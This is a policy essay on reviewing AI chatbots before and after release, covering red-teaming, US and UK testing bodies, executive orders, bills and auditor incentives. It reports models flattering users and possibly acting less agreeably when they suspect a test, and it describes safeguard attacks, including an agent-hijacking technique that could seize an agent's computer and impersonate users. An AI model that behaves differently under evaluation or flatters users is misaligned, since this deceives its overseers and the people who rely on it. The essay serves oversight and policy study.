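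Experts informally tested jAImes, a chatbot about Parkinson's disease run by a patient foundation, for six months. It then opened to the public without a formal validation study. Reviewers later examined the whole record of conversations. Most of the exchanges that software had flagged turned out not to be critical, but in one a user was explicitly suicidal and the emergency procedure didn't start. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* argues for studying such systems in live use, where it says the most serious kinds of failure became identifiable. It also rejects monitoring as a substitute for testing before release, since finding the missed message afterwards didn't help the person who sent it.

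### What outside testers have caught

The clearest successes of outside testing involve security and deliberate misuse. The UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, including some that let harmful material through without triggering moderation, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI changed the product, its enforcement or the training of its filters, and the institute attacked the safeguards again.

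The testers had about three months and met OpenAI's staff roughly once a week. They could use prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the software that monitors conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers didn't have to keep starting again. They had far more access than a customer would, which let them find faults that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to reach. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger.

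OpenAI wrote this account and didn't date each fix, so some may have come after the July launch. At least some almost certainly came before it, because the work began on prototypes two months earlier and went in repeated rounds.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it learn how the system was built, but it found two serious flaws only when it attacked the released product. Its experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. Then they added a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

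Testing before release therefore missed these flaws, which CAISI found by continuing to test afterwards. With a few more weeks before launch, the same team might have found them in time, but it might also have stopped at its first conclusion, that they were harmless. Testers with less time tend to find less. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, a safety research group, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found three partial weaknesses.

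For GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI again describes internal and external attempts to break the safeguards, followed by repairs. It also monitors the released model for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools, which the company says takes significant computing power.

There is no comparable public example of an outsider finding an everyday harm, such as flattery or dependence, and getting it fixed before a mass release. The nearest is Common Sense Media's testing of ChatGPT for teenagers, which began before launch, but the group still rated the product an unacceptable risk. One reason for the lack of examples is that governments sent their testers to look for threats to national security. Another is that a company can hardly dispute an attack that works, whereas an outsider who says a chatbot is too agreeable has to persuade the company that this is a fault, when its users may be asking for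 more.

### How little research follows products into use

Most tests that reviewers need start as research. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written at five leading companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. They found that company research increasingly focused on training models to behave well and testing them before release.

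Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for subjects that matter once people use a product, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with any of these. The percentages are shares of all the papers on generative AI, including thousands unrelated to safety, so they don't show how much of the safety research deals with real use. After dividing credit for joint papers, they counted 6 company papers and 16 university papers on how AI affects behaviour, and none on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots.

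A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and the sample ends just as this work was picking up. In March 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a randomised trial in which nearly a thousand people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Since people chose how much to use it, the trial couldn't show whether heavy use caused the loneliness.

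Strauss and colleagues attribute much of the gap to limited access to data. Companies hold the conversations, error reports and usage records, and have commercial and legal reasons not to publish them. University researchers mostly work from incidents that reach the press and a few sets of old conversations, so the people most willing to publish bad news about a product usually have the least data on it. An outside reviewer with a right to see the data could help close the gap, even if it reviewed only products that had already launched.

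### Slow harms, rare harms and tests that models recognise

A short test can't reveal what a year with a chatbot does to someone. A tester could simulate part of that year by scripting 200 daily conversations with the same imaginary user, running them overnight and checking whether the assistant becomes more flattering or more possessive as its memory of the user grows. OpenAI already used a harder set of realistic, multi-turn test conversations for ChatGPT Agent. Simulated conversations can show how the assistant's behavior changes, but not how they would affect a person, because a simulated user doesn't lose sleep or stop seeing friends.

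Finding out whether a companion app harms people over months requires a long trial more than a large one. If 2% of people developed a serious problem over six months without the app and 3% did with it, the difference among 50 million users would be 500,000 people. A trial with about 3,800 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. This is a small trial by these companies' standards, but it would take six months however much they spent. By then the developer may have replaced the model more than once, so the results would apply better to companion apps in general than to the current version.

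Running a small trial for longer does little to reveal rare harms if it includes nobody in crisis. Dangerous conversations written by testers can show that a fault exists, but not how often real users will trigger it. For example, Mount Sinai's doctors could tell that the asthma advice was wrong, but they couldn't say how many people with asthma would describe their symptoms that way.

Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew it was under evaluation. A year earlier, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators, "I think you're testing me", during a test for political flattery, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Flattery was also the fault that OpenAI had missed in GPT-4o. If a model is less agreeable when it suspects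 a test, a good score may be weak evidence of how it treats a lonely user. OpenAI accepted in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, a pass becomes less reliable as evidence, more so than a fail. A model that gives dangerous advice has shown that it can do so, even if it recognised the test. Reviewers can also compare its test answers with its answers in a random sample of real conversations from an early stage of release. If the answers in real conversations are clearly worse, the test scores were too high.

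### Which harms need which method

The cases support review before release for some harms much more strongly than for others.

| Harm | Where it is likely to show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent bad behaviour, such as flattery or hostility | Tests before release, if someone looks for it | Signs existed before launch for both Bing and GPT-4o |
| A safeguard that doesn't work | Tests of the whole product before release | ChatGPT Health's crisis banner |
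| A flaw that a skilled attacker could use | Long outside testing, before and after release | UK institute's reports; CAISI's two flaws |
| Bad advice in unusual cases | Targeted tests, then checks on real conversations in each stage | The asthma answers; the message jAImes missed |
| Dependence and other slow harms | Comparison groups followed for months | Little evidence in either direction |
| Effects on schools, jobs or public debate | Monitoring after mass release | No test before release could settle it |

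The first two rows are the best argument for outside review. These faults were neither rare nor subtle, and finding them would have taken only days. With Bing and GPT-4o, people had noticed problems before launch, and each company launched anyway. More testing by the same staff might not have helped. An outside reviewer who had access to the complaints and the testers' notes could have made the company respond to them, and one who also had the power to delay the launch could have required a response before release.

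Ongoing testing is more useful than a fixed review period for finding flaws an attacker could exploit, because testers get better as they learn the product. OpenAI concluded that continuing work with the two government bodies can be more valuable than a single evaluation before launch. A rule could require some weeks of outside testing before a mass release and continued access for the testers afterwards.

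The case for review is weakest, and the case for staged release strongest, when harms develop slowly. A six-week review cannot detect dependence that takes six months to develop. But the reviewer can check that the company has set up a comparison group, that it will measure loneliness and sleep as well as thumbs-up clicks, and that someone has decided in advance what result would stop the next stage. If a companion app reached a million users without such a plan, its maker would have little better evidence about dependence at 50 million than it had at the start.

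## Government as the reviewer

To change how Microsoft launched Bing or how OpenAI launched its flattering update, an outside reviewer would have needed access to the testers' complaints and the power to make the company answer them. Only a government can require both. A private auditor turned away by a company can complain publicly or quit, but an official with legal authority can seek a court order, which the company risks heavy fines for defying.

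A public reviewer also doesn't need the developer's money, so she loses nothing by reporting problems, and the developer can't replace her with someone more lenient.

Officials can also use information that private reviewers may not see. Someone has to compare a chatbot's answer about nuclear weapons with classified designs to judge whether it is dangerous. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, helped Anthropic build a filter for such conversations. Intelligence agencies may also know which hackers are trying to use a product, and for what. Access to secret information helps a lot in reviewing weapons and hacking risks, but hardly at all in reviewing a companion app's effect on lonely teenagers, because the government has no secret information about that.

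All this assumes a reviewer who has legal powers, enough skilled staff and the freedom to report what she finds. In 2026 the US government reviewed frontier models in several ways, and each fell short on at least one of these.

### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on reviewing the most advanced models before release. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The order Trump signed set the limit at 30 days.

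Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

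The order's 30 days come before release to the partners, so the public may wait longer, though news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would comply. One that offered none would break no law, because the arrangement is voluntary. Trump also ruled out using the order to create any compulsory licence or permit. For comparison, the UK's testers spent about three months on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

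The release is therefore staged, with the government getting the model first and selected organisations second. Many of those organisations will use the model for security work, so they are a poor sample of its eventual users.

Officials finished the detailed framework by early August and decided to show it only to the companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Companies would keep a model in a high-security environment during the review and log everyone who accessed it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes the review more relevant to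 the eventual product, but too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face break-in.

The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. A check before release would be most useful for these models, because nobody can recall them once they are downloaded, although supporters of open models worry, with some reason, that review would end up restricting them.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

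Ten days after Trump ruled out compulsory licensing, his Commerce Department forced two of the world's most capable models out of use. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its newly released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He relied on a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The restriction also covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, DW reported. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were American, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

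Two weeks later the department allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time making sure the model was in "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, and to work with the government on future releases.

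Lutnick's action is the best evidence that a government can stop a mass product quickly and without a lawsuit like Florida's. But he acted after the release, so it was closer to a recall than a review.

The basis for the decision is also unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the action and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says officials justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic has said that it tested the model with government officials beforehand and that they assured it the model was safe. If Anthropic's account is right, the government restricted a model that its own officials had called safe.

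A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not very frightened of the model. The administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for almost a year over the company's limits on military use of Claude. Nobody outside the government has the evidence to confirm or refute the commentator's suspicion. If the government had published its reasons, people could have judged whether Lutnick was protecting the public or punishing a critic.

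Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The government had not issued a formal order. OpenAI added that it didn't think such a process should become permanent.

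After June, any developer that considered skipping the voluntary review knew what could happen to its product. Cato called the result a licensing system in disguise, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress called the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The two groups, which disagree about most regulation, are probably right that the government has more power over frontier releases than the order gives it. But that power would be hard to use against everyday harms, because export controls concern foreigners' access to sensitive technology and offer no obvious way to stop a chatbot that is bad for teenagers in Ohio.

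### The testing centres in Washington and London

Most of the US government's expertise in testing AI models for safety is in a small unit of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the unit test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already had, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The unit doesn't block releases under these agreements, but its findings could affect how and when a model comes out, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* notes.

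CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. At the rough prices that Brundage and colleagues give, that would pay for at most ten moderate-assurance audits a year, with nothing left for research. CAISSI would need far more money to review every important change at every large company.

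The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned. The head of the centre's parent institute has run the centre since, alongside his main job.

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies the dangers of advanced AI, tests models and advises ministers. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, including people who had left leading AI companies, and it advertised research salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. But when the government set up the institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. Developers give it access by agreement. If it found a serious fault the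 day before a launch, it could warn the company and the minister, but the company could still launch.

One advantage of the British approach is that a company has less reason to hide a weakness from a tester who can't punish it. This probably helped the institute get such deep access to OpenAI's safeguards. But because the institute has no power over releases, it depends on the companies' willingness to cooperate. A company that disliked the results could end the arrangement, or offer the next model only a week before launch.

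Money only partly solves the staffing problem. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies, which pay salaries universities can't match. Governments have the same problem competing for them. But a reviewer of mass products needs many people who aren't AI researchers. Clinicians write the crisis scenarios, statisticians decide how many conversations to test, and child psychologists know what a 13-year-old is likely to ask. AI companies haven't hired most of these people, so a public body could recruit them more easily than it could recruit experts in the inner workings of models.

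### National security and ordinary users

The US reviews mainly concern national security. The classified test in the June order measures hacking ability, and PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described the order as vetting for national security risks. CAISI's agreements concentrate on hacking and biological weapons. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that from what has leaked, the framework doesn't seem to address many of the main worries about AI safety.

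Adding a few tests later would not be enough to fix the security review. The order puts the treasury secretary, the head of the NSA and the homeland security department in charge of designing it, and these officials know about bank fraud, spying and attacks on power stations. They would never review a companion app with 50 million users and a weak model, and they would review a leading assistant only because of its hacking ability.

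NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still builds part of what a compulsory system would need, a government test to detect when a model has become dangerous. That is true for hacking, but the order doesn't ask anyone to develop similar tests for everyday harms. To cover those, a government would have to test how assistants respond to a suicidal user or an asthma attack, and then publish how many failures it will accept.

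Other parts of the US government do have relevant powers. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to hand over information about how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies test for harm. It didn't need their consent. But the products were already in use, and the commission doesn't approve chatbots before release.

The UK institute has a somewhat broader scope. In 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute has continued to study how AI persuades people and how many Britons turn to it for emotional support. That research could help someone write a standard for companion apps.

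### Bills in Congress

Two bills would give federal review a firmer legal basis. Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, compared with 30 days under the June order. On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. Warner has promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

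In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who questioned Marcus at the 2023 hearing, introduced a bill that would make testing compulsory. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories have supercomputers and scientists with security clearance, would review them. A developer would have to hand over information on request, including the model's code and weights, and couldn't deploy a covered system without taking part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

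The bill sets no standard a model must pass before release, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly. The department would, however, have to propose a permanent system to Congress. The minimum fine may also be too low. If 100 million subscribers paid even $5 a month for ChatGPT, they would bring in about $17 million a day, so a company might pay the minimum rather than miss a launch date. A judge's order to stop would be a stronger threat.

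The bill lists dangers ranging from loss of control and weapons to threats to civil liberties and jobs. That list is broader than the June order's, but because the bill's trigger is based on computation, it would still miss a popular app built on a weak model.

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing AI agents that had broken into outside systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling innovation and signalled that the House would not act before its recess. Cruz was negotiating a separate bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, but those talks had also stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he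 was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

Trump, meanwhile, preferred a voluntary accord with the companies, which he and their leaders signed on the day Cruz objected.

### Who the reviewers answer to

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in *The Information* that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

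Critics fear that the White House could change or soften findings to please the technology industry. No altered finding is publicly known, and the AP's sources were anonymous. The evidence about publication is stronger. Administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they put the June order into effect, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and the centre still wasn't publishing in November.

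A White House official told *The Information* that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House decides AI policy. That complaint is plausible, since Commerce had pulled two models from the market without a review by other agencies. Some people outside the government also think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, but it pointed to a new "Super Intelligence Force" and to a report on risks that Trump has commissioned from his science advisers.

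A White House official said of the framework that the government had no duty to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished by September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is a good argument for keeping the test questions secret, but it doesn't cover the procedure, such as who decides, how long they have and how a company can appeal. Secrecy may also weaken the review. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported an industry worry that companies left out of the briefing won't volunteer for a process they know so little about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on the other hand, commented on a draft.

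A deeper difficulty is that the White House wants the industry to grow. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar and asked him to help keep the US ahead in the technology. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It both promoted nuclear reactors and judged whether they were safe, and by the early 1970s so few people trusted its judgement that Congress split it up and gave safety regulation to a separate body. The government is also a large customer for AI. If the officials reviewing a model also want it for the armed forces, they may hesitate to publish its faults, or may be harder on a company that won't sell on their terms.

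### What the FDA has that CAISSI lacks

Political pressure reaches the FDA too, but the public can see more of it. In 2011 the agency was ready to let girls under 17 buy a morning-after pill without a prescription, but Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled it. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, said publicly that her scientists had found the pill safe for this age group, and in 2013 a federal judge ordered the government to lift the restriction. Hamburg couldn't stop Sebelius, but she could put the disagreement on record, which gave the judge something to rule on. An AI reviewer with a legal duty to publish its findings, with dangerous details removed, could create the same kind of record.

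Unlike the AI testers, the FDA can also block a sale, so companies bring it the data. A public reviewer doesn't always need this power. The AP's article compares AI testing with the government's crash tests for cars. American carmakers certify their own models before sale, while the car safety agency tests some of them, publishes the results and orders recalls. The agency is effective partly because it can buy any car from a dealer and crash-test it, whereas an AI reviewer needs the developer's help to examine much more than the model's answers.

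Drug makers have paid the FDA for reviews since 1992. The fee is now more than $4 million for a typical application with clinical data, and fees from industry supply nearly half of the agency's budget. This weakens the claim that a public reviewer is free of the industry's money, but a drug maker pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take its application elsewhere. The industry has more influence over the terms, because every five years it negotiates with the agency over what the fees will pay for, before Congress renews them.

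In return, the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions, which may have led it to rush some of them. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, an AI law that automatically lifts a cap on users when the review deadline passes could cause the same rush, unless the reviewer can request a short extension and give reasons.

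A threshold of tens of millions of users would make such fees easy to collect, because only large products would owe them. If the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and Claude each paid $5 million a year, the reviewer would have $25 million a year, two and a half times CAISI's budget. Congress could still fund reviews of products too small to owe the fee.

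## Paid auditors and industry bodies as the reviewer

A government reviewer can run short of money and staff, and politicians can tell it to stop publishing. Supporters of private review think outside firms and non-profits could do much of the work faster, with better specialists and less political interference.

A firm that charges $1 million for an audit can hire another team when more companies want one, while CAISI has to wait for Congress to increase its funding. Private reviewers can also specialise. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, describes some assessors who use different methods to check a developer's safety conclusions and others who supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A small group of child psychologists could test every large company's assistant for teenagers. The president can't move a private auditor's staff to the White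 House, because the auditor doesn't work for him, though it does have to worry about the developer that pays it.

Private inspection has worked before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the first TÜV inspection company to a steam boiler explosion that killed someone at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into that company. An association that insures boilers loses money when one explodes, so it wants its inspectors to find faults. But a company that launches an AI assistant bears only part of the harm it causes, and may prefer an inspector who finds fewer faults.

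Good private auditors are also scarce. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the checking of AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's main problems. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that nobody can audit a role they don't understand, so an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Very few organisations could assemble such a team to audit ChatGPT.

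### Auditors the developer hires

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company sets up controls to monitor its models, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems found.

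Trump called the accord morally binding but announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft, which launched the Bing chatbot, isn't among the signatories.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold the first board review by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. So a company may hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to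 finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor on December 31, release a new assistant in January before the audit is finished, and still keep its promise.

Like the June order, the accord is mostly about national security. The controls have to cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other people's computers.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope, or check controls that it helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in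 the industry, adds that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. If customers can't tell a good audit from a bad one, a firm that takes three months will lose work to one that takes three weeks.

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic holds that an independent evaluator should have no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

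METR fits this description fairly well, since it has traditionally been funded by donations and has not charged developers for evaluations. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic also chose as an evaluator, is harder to classify. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude to large companies. It is far too big to depend on that income, but it gains when customers trust Claude.

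### Yearly audits and checks before release

In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, making Illinois the first American state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The $3 million maximum is about 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audits cover.

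Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification the act's main advance over the laws in California and New York, where companies mostly describe their own safety work. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the act, and much of the act requires companies to write a safety framework and follow it. A company whose framework promised little would likely do well in the audit as long as it followed that framework.

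The audit is also poorly timed for a review before release. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a large developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must separately have a yearly audit. The act doesn't appear to require the auditor to check the report first. If a company launches a model in January and its auditor reports in December, people will have used the model for eleven months, and the company may already have replaced it.

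A yearly audit can still show whether a company keeps its promises, which a check just before launch can't do very well. An auditor who reads a year of records can see how often staff raised concerns and how often managers overruled them. If the auditors of OpenAI or Microsoft had found that managers launched products despite testers' complaints, they could have warned the board before the next launch.

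Auditing a company's procedures can miss a dangerous product. PIP, a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP's implants. The inspectors announced their visits in advance, and PIP hid the silicone before they arrived. An auditor who reads an AI company's test procedures but never runs the tests could make the same mistake.

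The European Union comes closer to a check before release. In 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. A signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own evaluations. But the company doesn't need outsiders if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't find any.

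The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it also rewards a company for not finding one. It should become less important as the market grows. The European think tank interface has asked the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators and help pay for new ones through grants and competitions, which would make it harder for companies to claim that they couldn't find one.

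| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What outsiders see | Can the reviewer stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The board committee gets the auditor's report | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Audit results, under the act's publication rules | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Usually the developer | The AI Office gets evaluators' reports with the developer's own | No, but the developer must judge the risks acceptable |

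### Licensing the auditors

Several governments want to decide who may call themselves an AI auditor. California passed two complementary laws in 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations, the usual American name for private bodies that check AI companies. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license these organisations, so a bill may follow in early 2027. These summaries come from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, which is enthusiastic about the California bills and testified for them.

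A register can keep out incompetent firms and strike off dishonest ones, but it may also keep out useful people. California will have to define "audit" carefully, or a university laboratory that tests a chatbot and publishes the results might need to register first.

California's existing law, SB 53, also depends on this market. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and relies on government bodies to verify their claims. The report concludes that the state will need a stronger supply of evaluators for this to work.

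Anthropic takes a more relaxed view of licensing. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hardly any everyday harm would meet that test. The draft would also override some state laws, which could put the Illinois audits in doubt, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

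Licensing does not address the main conflict of interest if the developer can still choose among the licensed auditors, because each auditor knows the developer could hire another.

### What happens when a company chooses its own auditor

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that was hiding enormous debts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed as a result the next year.

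The Transparency Coalition sees Andersen's collapse as a reason to trust auditors, because a single fraud can destroy one. Koivula and Tlaie draw the opposite lesson, which is not to trust an auditor that depends on its client. Andersen did not report honestly even though it risked ruin.

A little algebra shows why both can be right. Let *V* be the profit an auditor expects from a client in future, and *q* the chance that an honest bad report would cost it that client. Let *L* be what the auditor loses if someone exposes a false report, and *c* the chance that this happens. Honesty pays when

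*cL* > *qV*

Suppose a client is worth $3 million to the auditor, an unfavorable report has a 50% chance of losing that client, and being exposed for a dishonest report would cost the auditor $10 million. Then the auditor has a financial incentive to be honest only if the chance of exposure is above 15%. If somebody else assigns the auditor to the client, the chance of losing the client over an unfavorable report falls close to zero, and even a small chance of exposure is enough. Checking some of the auditor's work at random raises the chance of exposure.

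After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Congress still let companies choose and pay their auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of a different system comes from industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions several times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Factories chose their auditors and paid them directly, much as developers will under the White House accord.

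Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years, those factories had randomly assigned auditors, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of doing the work properly. Other technicians repeated the readings at a random sample of these factories soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely the two sets of readings agreed. The remaining factories carried on as before.

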